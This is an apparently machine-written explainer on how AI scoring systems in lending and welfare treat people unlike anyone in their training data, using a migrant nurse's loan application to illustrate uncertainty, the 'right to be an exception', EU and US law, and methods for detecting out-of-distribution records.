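# How an AI evaluator should act on a person its training data never described

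## What it means for a person to fall outside the training data

Lenders, employers, welfare offices and hospitals use AI systems to judge people. An *evaluator* is a system of this kind that takes a person's record and returns a score, a rank or a recommendation. Its developers supply the records of many earlier people, usually with their outcomes, and a training procedure fits a rule that connects the two. The *training distribution* is the range and frequency of cases in those records. An *unfamiliar person* is someone whose record has no similar cases in the training distribution, or too few to support a score. Machine learning researchers call such a case "out-of-distribution".

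Being unfamiliar to an evaluator is different from being a bad risk. Most evaluators can't indicate which applies, because they return a number for everybody.

### From a record to a score

*Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, examines the model that the city of Rotterdam used between 2017 and 2021 to pick welfare recipients for fraud investigations. Outsiders can rarely inspect an evaluator, but the city handed this one over. Each recipient's record held 315 inputs, including age, language skills and caseworkers' comments. The model consisted of 500 decision trees. Each tree applied up to nine tests to the record, such as whether the recipient was female, and the result of each test determined the next step until the record reached an endpoint with a numerical value. The software combined the values from all 500 trees and scaled the result to a score between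 0 and 1. The city then ranked everyone by score and referred the top tenth for investigation.

This procedure gives every record a score, because each record takes some branch at every question until it reaches an endpoint. Rotterdam's training data contained 52 people under the age of 27, where a representative sample would have had about 880, and age was by far the most influential input. The model still gave a 24-year-old a score in the same format as everyone else's.

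In scikit-learn's *HistGradientBoostingClassifier*, a free program for building tree models of this sort, the treatment of a blank field depends on whether that field had blanks in the training data. If it did, the program works out from those cases which branch a blank should take. If it didn't, the program sends the person down whichever branch held the most training cases.

In an invented example, a nurse with no domestic credit record applies for a loan eight months after arriving in the country. The lender's model learned only from borrowers with at least two years of records, and it gives the nurse a 0.20 probability of repayment.

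The number could come from a model with two inputs: n, the number of on-time payments in the past 24 months, and j, which is 1 for a steady job and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model computes z = −2.0 + 0.2n + 0.6j and converts z to a probability with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). An employed borrower with 24 on-time payments gets z = 3.4, or a probability of 0.97. An employed borrower with ten gets a probability of 0.65. Suppose nobody in the training data had fewer than ten on-time payments. The lender's software enters the nurse's blank history as n = 0, which gives z = −1.4 and a probability of 0.20.

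In the training data, a low count always meant missed payments. The nurse's count is zero because no payment ever fell due, but the model has no input that could record this. The nurse's score depends on how the software handles blanks, not on any evidence about people like the nurse. If the software had sent the blank down the majority branch, and most past borrowers had repaid, the same nurse would have looked like a good risk.

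Neural networks, which pass a record through layers of weighted sums, have a form of the same problem. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) explains why a common type of network extends its last trend. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into regions and fits a straight line (or its many-dimensional equivalent) in each. The outermost regions have no outer edge, so their lines continue indefinitely. A network trained on the curve x² between −3 and 3 will follow something close to the line 6x − 9 beyond 3. At x = 6 that line gives 27, but the correct answer is 36. The network performs the same operation on unfamiliar input as on familiar input, so it produces an answer just as readily.

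Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found a gentler failure in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They tested networks on eight datasets of images and text, and as inputs became stranger, the outputs tended to drift towards a single constant, close to the best guess available without looking at the input. Strange inputs produced weaker signals inside the network, which left its built-in constants to determine the answer. A loan model that behaved this way would predict something near the overall repayment rate. Rocha and colleagues accept this result and limit their own claim to networks whose outputs have no bounds and whose layers do not rescale their signals. They add that the constant may be the more dangerous failure, since a plausible middling number arouses less suspicion than a wild one. Neither team studied loan applications, so a lender would have to test which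 way its own model errs.

There is some reason to think 0.20 is likely to be wrong about the nurse. Cookson, Guttman-Kenney and Mullins (2025), in *Immigration and Credit in America*, followed immigrants through a 10% sample of US credit files. Immigrants start with a blank file whatever their age or history abroad. Yet once they enter the credit market, their scores are on average 20 to 35 points higher than those of non-immigrants, and they later fall behind on payments less often. These figures cover only immigrants who obtained a Social Security number and got some credit, so they leave out anyone whom every lender turned away. An average also can't establish whether one particular nurse is a good borrower, but it is enough to show that a blank file doesn't imply a bad one.

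### How a record can be unfamiliar

Having no record, like the nurse, is the plainest case and the easiest to count. Kambara and Luce (2025), in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, a report from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, estimate that 7.0 million American adults, or 2.7%, had no credit record in December 2020. A further 9.8%, about 25 million people by the count in the Federal Reserve's *Alternative Data* (2025), had a record but no score. That makes roughly one adult in eight. Many of them are not newcomers to credit: 5.9% of adults had a record that had gone stale, with no recent activity, while 3.9% had too little history to score. (The Bureau's much-cited 2015 estimate put the share without a record in 2010 at 11.0%. The data behind it omitted some kinds of record, and the corrected figure for that year is 5.8%.)

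A person can also have a complete record in which every entry is ordinary but the combination is rare, so checking the fields one at a time would turn up nothing odd. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) points out that n yes-or-no attributes define 2ⁿ groups. Ten attributes make 1,024 groups, and twenty make over a million, more than many lenders have customers. Many welfare recipients are over 60, and many have a young child, but Braun and colleagues mention the two together as a combination the Rotterdam model was unlikely to encounter.

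Some traits have no place on the form. Elstner and Potthast (2026), in *Uniqueness-Aware Feature Engineering for Representing Humans in Algorithmic Decision Making*, observe that different facts matter for different people, while an evaluator uses one fixed list of inputs for everyone. In their model, the list includes a trait only if at least a share τ of people report it. With τ at 5% and 10,000 people, a trait that 400 of them report is dropped. This is reasonable because a rare trait offers too few cases to estimate its effect, but it disadvantages the people for whom that trait was important. The omission is hard to detect afterwards, because developers usually check the model against the same list of inputs. Elstner and Potthast have tested their remedy only on synthetic data, but the problem they describe exists whether or not the remedy works. Rotterdam's model allowed for only two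 genders. It also recorded many recipients' language as "0", a code that the city admitted it did not understand, and those recipients were overrepresented in the high-risk group. In the nurse's case, the form has no field for any loans repaid abroad.

The hardest case to catch is a record that looks familiar but whose meaning has changed. Daniel Mangrum and Crystal Wang describe one in Liberty Street Economics' *Credit Score Impacts from Past Due Student Loan Payments* (2025). When the US government suspended student loan payments in 2020, it had overdue loans marked as "current". Among borrowers who had been behind in 2019 but had not defaulted, the median credit score rose from 501 to 575 within a year. Before 2020, "current" meant that the borrower was keeping up with payments, but afterwards it could mean that no payments were due. The new records would still look like the older ones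 used to train a model, so a statistical measure of how far a record lies from the training data would not flag them.

### Why the rule fails these people

*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) gives four reasons why a person may fall outside the training data.

| Cause | What goes wrong | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | One type of case appears less often in the data than others | A medical condition that occurs once in a dataset of the general population |
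| Limited model capacity | The model is too simple for the pattern | A straight line fitted to a curved relationship, which works over part of the range only |
| Distribution shift | The model meets a different population from the one it learned from | A model built on US criminal justice data and used in the UK |
| Partial observability | The record lacks the fact that would tell two types of people apart | Graduate admissions in computer science that look only at major and grades, and so miss applicants with relevant work experience |

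Sampling bias is the only cause that fits well with the common assumption that exceptions are simply people under-represented in the data. Limited capacity can produce errors about people whom the data cover amply. Such a person is an exception to the rule without being unfamiliar in the sense used here, and more records of the same kind would not help, though a more flexible model might. The student loan borrowers are a case of distribution shift. The nurse is affected by both sampling bias, because the training data left out everyone with under two years of records, and partial observability, because no input separates "never borrowed" from "never paid". Collecting more two-year files would fix neither problem.

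The gap also tends to persist. Cen and Raghavan observe that a college never learns how the applicants it rejected would have done. Similarly, if the lender turns the nurse down at 0.20, it will never find out whether the nurse would have repaid, and the training data for the next version of the model won't include such a nurse either.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

*Epistemic uncertainty* comes from a lack of data or knowledge, and more evidence can reduce it. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from chance in the outcome, and remains however much similar data one collects. Cen and Raghavan give the example of forecasting tomorrow's temperature from past years' averages. The forecast improves if the forecaster also looks at today's temperature, so some of the uncertainty was epistemic. The uncertainty about what the wind will do overnight is aleatoric. For the nurse, proof of income or of past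 repayments would reduce the epistemic uncertainty. Whether the nurse falls ill next spring is a matter of chance, so no document available today can remove that uncertainty.

A single probability does not show this distinction. Suppose a second applicant has the same score as the nurse, 0.20, and a record that matches those of 1,000 past borrowers, 200 of whom repaid. The lender has good evidence that this applicant is unlikely to repay, but almost no evidence about whether the nurse will.

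Collecting more information about a person does not always help. Cen and Raghavan give the example of a model that judges a patient by the most similar past patients. Adding the patient's height and weight for every year of life makes the description more detailed but leaves fewer similar patients to compare, so it reduces one source of epistemic uncertainty and increases another.

The two kinds of uncertainty are also harder to separate than their definitions suggest. The position paper *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) counts missing inputs as a source of aleatoric uncertainty, whereas Cen and Raghavan's forecaster treats a missing input as something to obtain. The forecaster's view is more useful for a decision about a person. If a lender can obtain the missing fact, the uncertainty is reducible, even if the current form omits that fact.

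### When the evaluator is a language model

An employer or a lender can also ask for a judgement of a person's file from a large language model, a system that generates text after training on an enormous quantity of it. It is harder to tell whether a person falls outside such a model's training data. Braun and colleagues could count the 52 young people in Rotterdam's training data because they had that data. For most language models, nobody outside the developer can make such a count, because the training text is vast and mostly undisclosed.

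Even a full inventory of the training data would not settle whether it covers a particular person. The data can include a thousand articles about migrant nurses, enough for a model to write fluently about them, without any evidence on how their loans turned out. Sometimes the gap is visible from outside. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model trained mainly on English that has to work in a language with little available text. But when a migrant nurse applies in good English, the language of the application gives no sign of a gap.

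Language models have an advantage over a fixed form because they accept free text. The nurse can explain the blank history in a sentence, and the model can ask about it. The position paper argues that a pair of numbers, one for each kind of uncertainty, suits classification tasks better than it suits this sort of exchange. That seems right, because a doubt that looks permanent after the first message may disappear after the second.

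### Five possible responses

Faced with the nurse's file, an evaluator could do any of the following.

1. Score anyway: return 0.20 and say nothing more.
2. Abstain: give no score or recommendation.
3. Flag: return 0.20 together with a warning that the score is unreliable.
4. Ask for other evidence: request something that bears on repayment and that the nurse can supply, such as bank statements.
5. Defer: pass the decision to a human.

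Some of these combine. An evaluator might ask for bank statements first and defer if they do not settle the matter.

Abstaining is already routine in credit scoring. According to the Federal Reserve, FICO requires at least one credit account that is six months old and one that a lender has reported on within the past six months. The nurse has neither, so would get no score. Most creditors require a score before they will lend, so the nurse will probably not get the loan unless somebody judges the application another way.

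## Whether an unfamiliar person is owed different treatment

A lender that refuses the nurse at 0.20 without further consideration is not obviously doing anything wrong. Lenders turn people down every day, and any rule that works well for most applicants will produce bad results for some. The claim that the nurse is owed something better therefore needs an argument.

### The right to be an exception

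Cen and Raghavan supply one. Laid out step by step, it runs like this.

1. Every data-driven rule has exceptions, meaning people for whom it is unfit. Training procedures minimise average error, and developers then judge the result by its accuracy, which is another average. In a varied population, a rule that works on average will fail some individuals.
2. Nobody can list the exceptions in advance. A decision-maker who could do so would correct the rule for those people, and would hardly need the rule.
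3. A widely used rule repeats its mistake on the same person. Human judges err too, but in different ways, so a résumé that puts off one employer may appeal to the next.
4. Exceptions did nothing to deserve their position, and nobody should seriously harm a person without due care.
5. So a decision-maker should not presume that the rule suits the person at hand. It must first rule out that this person is an exception, and it must take more care when the possible harm is greater.

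An example shows why the third premise matters. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse one good applicant in ten. The chance that all five refuse a given good applicant is 1 in 100,000 if their mistakes are unrelated, but 1 in 10 if they all use the same model. The total number of wrongful refusals is the same in both cases, so the difference would not show up in any lender's accuracy figures.

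For the fourth premise, Cen and Raghavan draw on the idea of dignity and on American death penalty law. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the US Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences because a court must first consider the character and record of the individual offender. Cen and Raghavan apply this by requiring more scrutiny as the possible harm increases. A trivial decision needs only a cursory look, but when the possible harm is grave, the decision-maker should presume that the person is an exception until it has good grounds to think otherwise.

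The right concerns the quality of the evidence behind a decision, and does not depend on whether the decision turns out to be correct. This resolves an apparent gap between the second premise and the conclusion, which is how a lender can rule out that the nurse is an exception if nobody can identify exceptions. Cen and Raghavan imagine a rule that flips a coin. It will be right about some people, but nobody should use it to sentence a defendant, even one for whom it happens to give the right result. A careful decision can also be mistaken without violating anyone's right. This matters for people whom a lender refuses, because nobody will ever observe whether they would have repaid.

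The second premise is also less true of unfamiliar people than of exceptions in general. Cen and Raghavan say that if exceptions were simply the people whom the data represent poorly, they would be fairly predictable. The nurse's file is blank, and anyone who opens it can see that. Any refused applicant can say that they might be an exception, but the nurse's claim is stronger because there is a specific reason to think so.

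### The three factors, applied to the nurse

To decide whether a rule is fit for a particular person, Cen and Raghavan ask about harm, individualization and uncertainty.

*Harm* comes first because it sets the standard for the other two. A refused loan is much less serious than a prison sentence, but it can still keep the nurse from getting a car or a flat, and the harm grows if other lenders use the same model. The lender therefore owes the nurse more than a quick look at the application, but much less than the process a court owes a defendant.

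*Individualization* is how much relevant information about the person the rule takes into account. For a borrower with a two-year file, both of the model's inputs carry information. For the nurse, the payment count is a zero that the software inserted, so the score uses only one real fact about the nurse, the steady job. The same model can therefore be reasonably individualized for most applicants and barely individualized for a few.

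The nurse's case differs most from an ordinary refusal in how uncertain the estimate is. Both applicants have an estimated repayment probability of 0.20, but the other applicant's is based on 1,000 comparable borrowers and the nurse's on none. The lender can justify refusing the other applicant on that number, even though one in five such people would have repaid, but it can't justify refusing the nurse on it.

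It doesn't follow that the lender should grant the loan. When uncertainty is too great to justify a harm, Cen and Raghavan want the decision-maker to err towards causing less harm. How to do this is clearer for a judge deciding whether to jail somebody than for a lender, because a loan the nurse can't repay would harm both the nurse and the lender. Their proposed procedure for legal challenges makes some allowance for this, because the decision-maker can defend itself by showing that any alternative would take significant resources or do disproportionate harm to others. The most plausible reading is that the nurse has a right to further review, within reasonable limits on the resources it takes and the harm it does to others. Cen and Raghavan leave the measurement of harm to other frameworks, so those limits remain open.

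### The case for one rule for everybody

A further look usually means a look by a person, and people on average predict less accurately than formulas. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in which clinicians and simple formulas had predicted the same outcomes. The formulas did as well or better in nearly all of them. A 2000 meta-analysis of 136 studies by Grove and colleagues found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and clinicians were clearly better in 6% to 16%. The clinicians' experience made little difference, and they did worse relative to the formulas when they had interviewed the person. Kuncel and colleagues (2013) found that employers predicted job performance over 50% better when they combined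 their information about candidates by formula than when they combined it in their heads.

Letting an expert overrule a rule in unusual cases can produce more errors than always following the rule. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) reports that when clinicians could see a formula's answer and overrule it, they found too many exceptions and did worse than the formula alone. Suppose a rule is right about 950 people out of 1,000. A reviewer catches 60% of its mistakes, which is 30 people, but also overturns 10% of its correct decisions, which is 95 people. Although the reviewer has good judgement by most standards, the result is a net increase of 65 errors.

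In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li observed something like this at 15 companies that had introduced a job test for low-skilled service work but let managers hire against its advice. The managers who most often overruled the test hired workers who left sooner. If those managers had been acting on useful private knowledge, their hires should have stayed longer.

Besides making mistakes, an official who can make exceptions can favor friends or people who resemble the official, and this favoritism is hard to prove afterwards. People can also exploit exceptions. If a lender is lenient with applicants who have no credit history, a borrower with a bad history has a motive to hide it and apply as a newcomer.

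A single rule also supports equality, because it gives the same answer to everyone with the same record. Applicants can find out what the rule is and plan around it, whereas exceptions favour people who know how to ask. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argues in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that individual assessment is itself a form of generalisation. A loan officer who trusts the nurse because nurses have steady work has swapped one statistical rule for another, probably one that nobody has tested.

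The American experience with sentencing suggests that rigid rules don't deliver all of this. Cen and Raghavan recount that legislators adopted mandatory sentences to make punishment fairer and more consistent. One effect was to move discretion from judges to prosecutors, who could choose a charge to suit the sentence they wanted. Some juries refused to convict when death was the automatic penalty. But this argument is about who holds discretion, and it doesn't show that anyone uses it well.

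### Whether this evidence covers unfamiliar people

The research on formulas is strong, but most of it doesn't address the question the nurse's file raises. Researchers generally test a formula on new people from the same population they used to build it. This guards against a formula that has merely memorised its data, but it doesn't show how the formula performs on someone from outside that population.

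Averages make the problem worse because they can hide bad results for a small group, and unfamiliar people are almost always a small group. Suppose a formula beats experts by 10 percentage points on 98% of people and loses by 30 points on the other 2%. Its overall advantage is still 9.2 points, and nobody who saw only that figure would guess that the formula was failing the 2% badly.

A rule can be much less accurate when researchers test it on a new population. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a commercial model that warns hospitals of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, on about 27,700 patients in Michigan. The model scored a patient who developed sepsis higher than one who did not 63% of the time, compared with the 76% to 83% its developer had reported and the 50% expected by chance.

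None of this shows that a human would do better. A loan officer who has never met an applicant with a foreign repayment history has no more relevant experience than the model. But the officer may be able to notice that something is wrong. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts with 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we learn that the professor has just broken a leg. We should abandon the formula's prediction, and we need no clinical insight to do so. Meehl worried that experts would see such exceptions far too often.

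The nurse's file shows that no payment ever fell due. This is a checkable fact about the input, unlike an officer's feeling that the nurse seems trustworthy. The evidence from Grove and colleagues and from Hoffman, Kahn and Li is a good reason to distrust that feeling, but it gives no reason to ignore the fact.

A lender can meet most of the objections by writing the exception down as a rule that the score does not decide an application if no payment fell due in the past 24 months. Software can apply the rule to every applicant, which leaves little room for favouritism and satisfies the demand for equal treatment. Applicants could still game the rule, but the risk is smaller if the lender responds to a blank file by asking for evidence instead of applying a more lenient standard. This works only for exceptions that the lender can describe in advance. For a rare combination of ordinary entries,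 or a fact that the form never asked about, the lender must still rely on somebody's judgement, and Meehl's warning applies in full.

### Which group the nurse belongs to

Suppose the lender sets the score aside and finds from other statistics that 96% of employed nurses repay loans like this one, but only 80% of people who arrived in the country within the past year do. (These figures are invented.) The nurse belongs to both groups. Which figure is the nurse's probability of repaying?

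This is the *reference class problem*, which the logician John Venn described in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Every individual has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes, each with its own frequency. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. That advice works when one class contains the other. For example, statistics on migrant nurses would be preferable to statistics on nurses. It fails here because neither "nurses" nor "recent arrivals" contains the other, and the lender has no figures for people who are both and can't calculate them. If migrant nurses are a tiny share of each group, almost any repayment rate among them is consistent with the 96% and the 80%.

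A deeper doubt is whether one person has a single correct probability of repaying at all. If probabilities are frequencies, they belong to groups, and a person has one only as a member of some group. If they are degrees of belief, two lenders with different evidence can hold different ones without either making a mistake. If they are real tendencies of some definite strength, nobody can measure the nurse's tendency to repay, because the nurse will take out this loan only once. Alan Hájek's *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) argues that every major account of probability faces some version of this difficulty, and that we should treat probabilities as conditional from the start. On that view, "the nurse has a 0.20 probability of repaying" is incomplete unless it states the conditions under which the probability holds.

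In *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2023), the computer scientists Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein are more optimistic. They consider two models that fit the same data but disagree about many individuals. Developers can group the people on whom the models disagree and check how many of them repaid. The result will show that at least one model is wrong about that group, and the developers can correct it. Repeating this eventually yields two models that agree about almost everyone. This constrains individual probabilities, so a lender can't defend an arbitrary score by saying that all such scores are arbitrary.

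But the method needs outcomes. One model might give every newcomer a score of 0.20, while another, which sends missing values down the majority branch, gives them 0.90. If the data contain no newcomers, there are no repayments to check the scores against, and the disagreement can remain unresolved indefinitely.

The nurse's 0.20 is harder to justify than an ordinary probability with a debatable reference class, because nobody in the training data belongs to the nurse's class. Defenders of statistical rules can usually say that they judge a person by how similar people behaved, but this lender would be judging the nurse by whatever value its formula happens to give where it has no data.

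### What the law grants

Neither the EU nor the United States recognises a right called the "right to be an exception". Their laws mostly give people a right to human involvement, a right to an explanation, or both.

In the EU, the main provision is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). As the law firm Arthur Cox summarises it, people have a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, unless an exception applies. The exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A lender that relies on contract or consent must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

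In its 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. According to Arthur Cox, this applies if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when entering into or ending a contract. The court rejected credit bureaus' argument that Article 22 did not concern them because they only supplied a score and the lender made the decision. So a bank can't always avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the score implies. The same logic should apply to a lender whose software rejects everyone without a score, since no human has considered those applications either.

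For the nurse, the valuable part is the right to give their own view, because they can say that no payments were due. But Article 22 doesn't require the human reviewer to ask whether the model had any basis for its score. If a reviewer looks at the 0.20, finds no typing errors and confirms the refusal, they have intervened but have not done what Cen and Raghavan ask.

A ruling by the EU court, the CJEU, strengthened the right to an explanation in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary, notes that her credit score was good. According to the CJEU's press release, she was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision. Data Protection Hub's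 *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* explains that Dun & Bradstreet had to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, but did not have to hand over the algorithm. If the company claims trade secrecy, a court or regulator can examine the material in private.

The judgment suggests that it may be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. The nurse's lender could say that ten on-time payments would have raised the score from 0.20 to 0.65. This would help the nurse by revealing that the software had counted zero on-time payments when no payments were due, but it would not reveal that the model's training data included no comparable borrower.

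Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, that would have rewritten it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the new wording would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported that by March 2026 the member states had dropped that change from their first compromise text. A June draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), again describes Article 22 as a right but also widens the contract exception, so that a lender could rely on that exception even if a human could have made the decision just as well. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rudl, in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), expects the European Parliament to settle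 its own in February, and the two sides can negotiate only after that. The existing Article 22 applies until they agree.

The EU's AI Act goes further towards what Cen and Raghavan want, but later. It classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that a human can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against trusting it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. A reviewer who knows that the model learned only from two-year files is the sort of overseer Article 14 describes. Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision that seriously affects them, and of the decision's main elements.

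These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. Digital Policy Alert records the amendment as in force since 27 July, and the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch gives the new date for systems of this kind as 2 December 2027. The delay applies less clearly to Article 86 than to Article 14, because Article 86 is outside the postponed chapter on high-risk systems. But Article 86 covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and the classification rule is in that chapter, so applicants may find the article hard to use before December 2027.

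American law deals much less with human review and more with reasons for decisions. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its implementing regulation, a lender that refuses an application must generally notify the applicant within 30 days and either give the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the view that using a complicated model does not excuse a lender from this duty. The duty comes from the statute, so it would remain if the Bureau changed its guidance.

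A lender that uses a scoring system must name factors the system actually scored, but it needn't explain how or why they counted against the applicant. In the nurse's case, the factor is the number of on-time payments. Giving "too few on-time payments" as the reason would accurately describe the model's scoring but would mislead the nurse, who might reasonably conclude that somebody had reported a missed bill. The regulation's sample form includes a better reason, "no credit file", but the lender can give it only if its software kept a record that the history was blank before it filled in the zero.

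## Recognising that a case is unfamiliar

A lender can treat the nurse's file differently only if its software detects that the file is unusual. A program that does this, called a *detector*, takes a record and returns a novelty score, which does not predict repayment. The lender treats the record as unfamiliar if the score passes a threshold. Where the threshold belongs depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

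### Checking one field at a time

The simplest detector stores the smallest and largest training value of each field and raises an alarm if a new value falls outside that range. The nurse's payment count is 0 and the counts in the training data run from 10 to 24, so the detector raises an alarm.

This success is partly luck. If a single past borrower had missed every payment for two years, the range would start at 0 and the nurse would pass. A check for missing data is more reliable. Before the software fills any blanks, it records which fields are blank and raises an alarm if any of them was rarely or never blank in the training data. This catches the nurse whatever the range is, and shows the lender which field caused the alarm. The check has to run first because once the software has entered a zero, no later method can tell the nurse from somebody who missed every payment.

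Neither check can detect an odd combination of ordinary entries, such as a welfare recipient over 60 with a young child.

### The convex hull

Each training record can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per field. The *convex hull* of these points is the smallest region that contains all of them and has no dents or holes. Yousefzadeh and Cao (2022), in *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?*, use it to test whether a model has gone beyond its data. Given a new record x, the software finds non-negative weights α₁, …, αₙ that add up to 1 and bring the weighted average of the training records, Σαᵢxᵢ, as close to x as possible. If the remaining distance is zero, x is inside the hull. Otherwise the software returns the distance and the nearest point on the hull, which shows where x is unusual. The nurse is at (0 payments, steady job) and the nearest point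 is (10 payments, steady job), so the distance is ten payments.

The hull can detect unfamiliar combinations of values. In one of their examples, the patients in a training set are aged 25 to 60, but the Hispanic patients are all between 30 and 40. A 50-year-old Hispanic patient would pass a range check on every field and still fall outside the hull.

But many other people also fall outside the hull of the training records. Yousefzadeh and Cao found that 52% of the test records in a standard census dataset were outside it. For 7%, no training record had the same gender, race, country of origin, marital status and type of employer. The share outside was 54% in a credit dataset from FICO and 15% in a dataset of veterans with HIV, even though the veterans' training set had over 800,000 records. The test records came from the same datasets as the training records, so most of these people can't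 be unfamiliar in any useful sense. Yousefzadeh and Cao agree that a record outside the hull need not be out-of-distribution.

Other researchers have concluded that with more than 100 fields, practically every new record is outside the hull. Cao and Yousefzadeh (2022), in *Clueless AI*, argue that the test is still useful because many datasets have fewer fields and extrapolation can be common without being trivial. One of their examples, a young, well-educated immigrant who applies for a car loan, is similar to the nurse. They want the EU's AI Act to require that every decision come with a statement of whether the model extrapolated and in what respects. The "in what respects" part is the valuable one, because loan officers would soon ignore a bare notice that applied to half of all applicants but could use one that included the field and the distance.

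The distance needs care too. One patient in the veterans' data is 189 units from the hull, and the differences that Yousefzadeh and Cao list produce that figure only if nobody rescaled the fields. As a result, the platelet count accounts for 42% of the squared distance. The patient's creatinine, a marker of kidney trouble, is ten times the level at the nearest point on the hull, yet it accounts for 0.3%, because creatinine comes in small numbers. Missing data can also slip in disguised as a quantity. One FICO applicant has a value of −8 for the share of instalment debt still owing, and the nearest point on the hull has 12. A negative share makes no sense, so −8 is presumably a code for missing information. (The paper calls these people traders, but a "trade" in a credit file is an account.)

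The hull can also include unfamiliar cases, because it covers gaps in the training data. If the data contained only students of 20 and pensioners of 70, a 45-year-old could still fall inside it.

### Distance from past borrowers

A *nearest-neighbour* detector would notice that gap. It finds the k training records closest to x, often with k = 10, and averages their distances:

d(x) = (1/k) Σ ‖x − xᵢ‖, summed over the k nearest records.

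The software first divides each field by its standard deviation, so that platelets and creatinine count equally. If the standard deviation of on-time payments is 3, and at least ten employed borrowers made exactly ten payments, the nurse's score is 10/3, or about 3.3. A typical borrower has ten nearly identical records in the data and scores close to 0. The method's weakness is that every field counts equally whether or not it matters, so fifty irrelevant fields can hide the one that makes a person unusual.

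The *Mahalanobis distance* also takes account of how fields vary together:

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)].

Here μ is the average training record, and Σ is now the covariance matrix, which records how much each field varies and how closely each pair of fields is linked. If income and rent have a correlation of 0.9, an applicant whose income and rent are both two standard deviations above average has a distance of 2.1. An applicant with the same income but rent two standard deviations below average has a distance of 8.9, because that combination is very rare, even though the two rents are equally far from average.

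This formula works best if the records form a single oval cloud. If the data contained only students and pensioners, a 45-year-old would be near the average age and so would look more typical than anyone in the data.

For neural networks, researchers often compute both distances from the network's *features*, the numbers in its last internal layer, instead of from the original record. For the Mahalanobis distance, they usually measure the distance to the average of each known class and keep the smallest.

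### Confidence and disagreement

Some detectors use only the model's output. A classifier produces a raw number zₖ for each label k, and the softmax formula turns these numbers into probabilities: pₖ = e^(zₖ) / Σ e^(zⱼ). The largest is the *maximum softmax probability* (MSP), and a low value suggests an unfamiliar case. The method needs no access to the training data, which is partly why it is popular.

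Maximum softmax probability (MSP) would wrongly rate the nurse, who resembles nobody in the data, as more familiar than an employed borrower in the data with ten on-time payments. The model gives the nurse a 0.20 probability of repayment and so a 0.80 probability of default, which makes the MSP 0.80, compared with 0.65 for the borrower.

The *energy score* is E(x) = −log Σ e^(zₖ), and a high value suggests an unfamiliar case. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between the raw numbers zₖ, whereas the energy also reflects their overall size, which is often smaller for strange inputs. But a model with two outcomes, such as the lender's, usually fixes the raw number for default at 0. The energy then equals log(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of repayment, so it would be as high for every well-documented bad risk as for the nurse.

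An *ensemble* is a set of models that developers train on the same task with different random starting points or different samples of the data. If the models disagree about a person, the data probably don't settle the matter. The usual measure uses entropy, H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 0 for a certain outcome and 1 for a coin flip:

disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction).

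Suppose one model gives the nurse a probability of 0.20 and another gives 0.90 because they handle blanks differently. The average prediction is 0.55, which has an entropy of 0.99. The entropies of the two separate predictions average 0.60, so the disagreement is about 0.40. Both models give 0.20 to the second applicant, whose record matches 1,000 past borrowers, so the disagreement is 0. The disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty and the average of the separate entropies measures aleatoric uncertainty, which a single probability can't distinguish. But this works only if the models handle blanks differently. If every model in the ensemble receives a zero for the nurse's blank history, they may all predict something near 0.20, and the disagreement will be close to 0 for the nurse too.

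### How common a record is

A *density model* estimates p(x), how common records like x are in the training data, and treats rare records as unfamiliar. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, show why even a perfect density model can mislead. In their example, familiar cases follow a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar cases follow a curve of the same shape centred on 2. The values 1.5 and −1.5 are equally rare among familiar cases, so the density model gives them the same score. But 1.5 is 2.7 times as common among unfamiliar cases as among familiar ones, while −1.5 is about 150 times as common among familiar cases as among unfamiliar ones.

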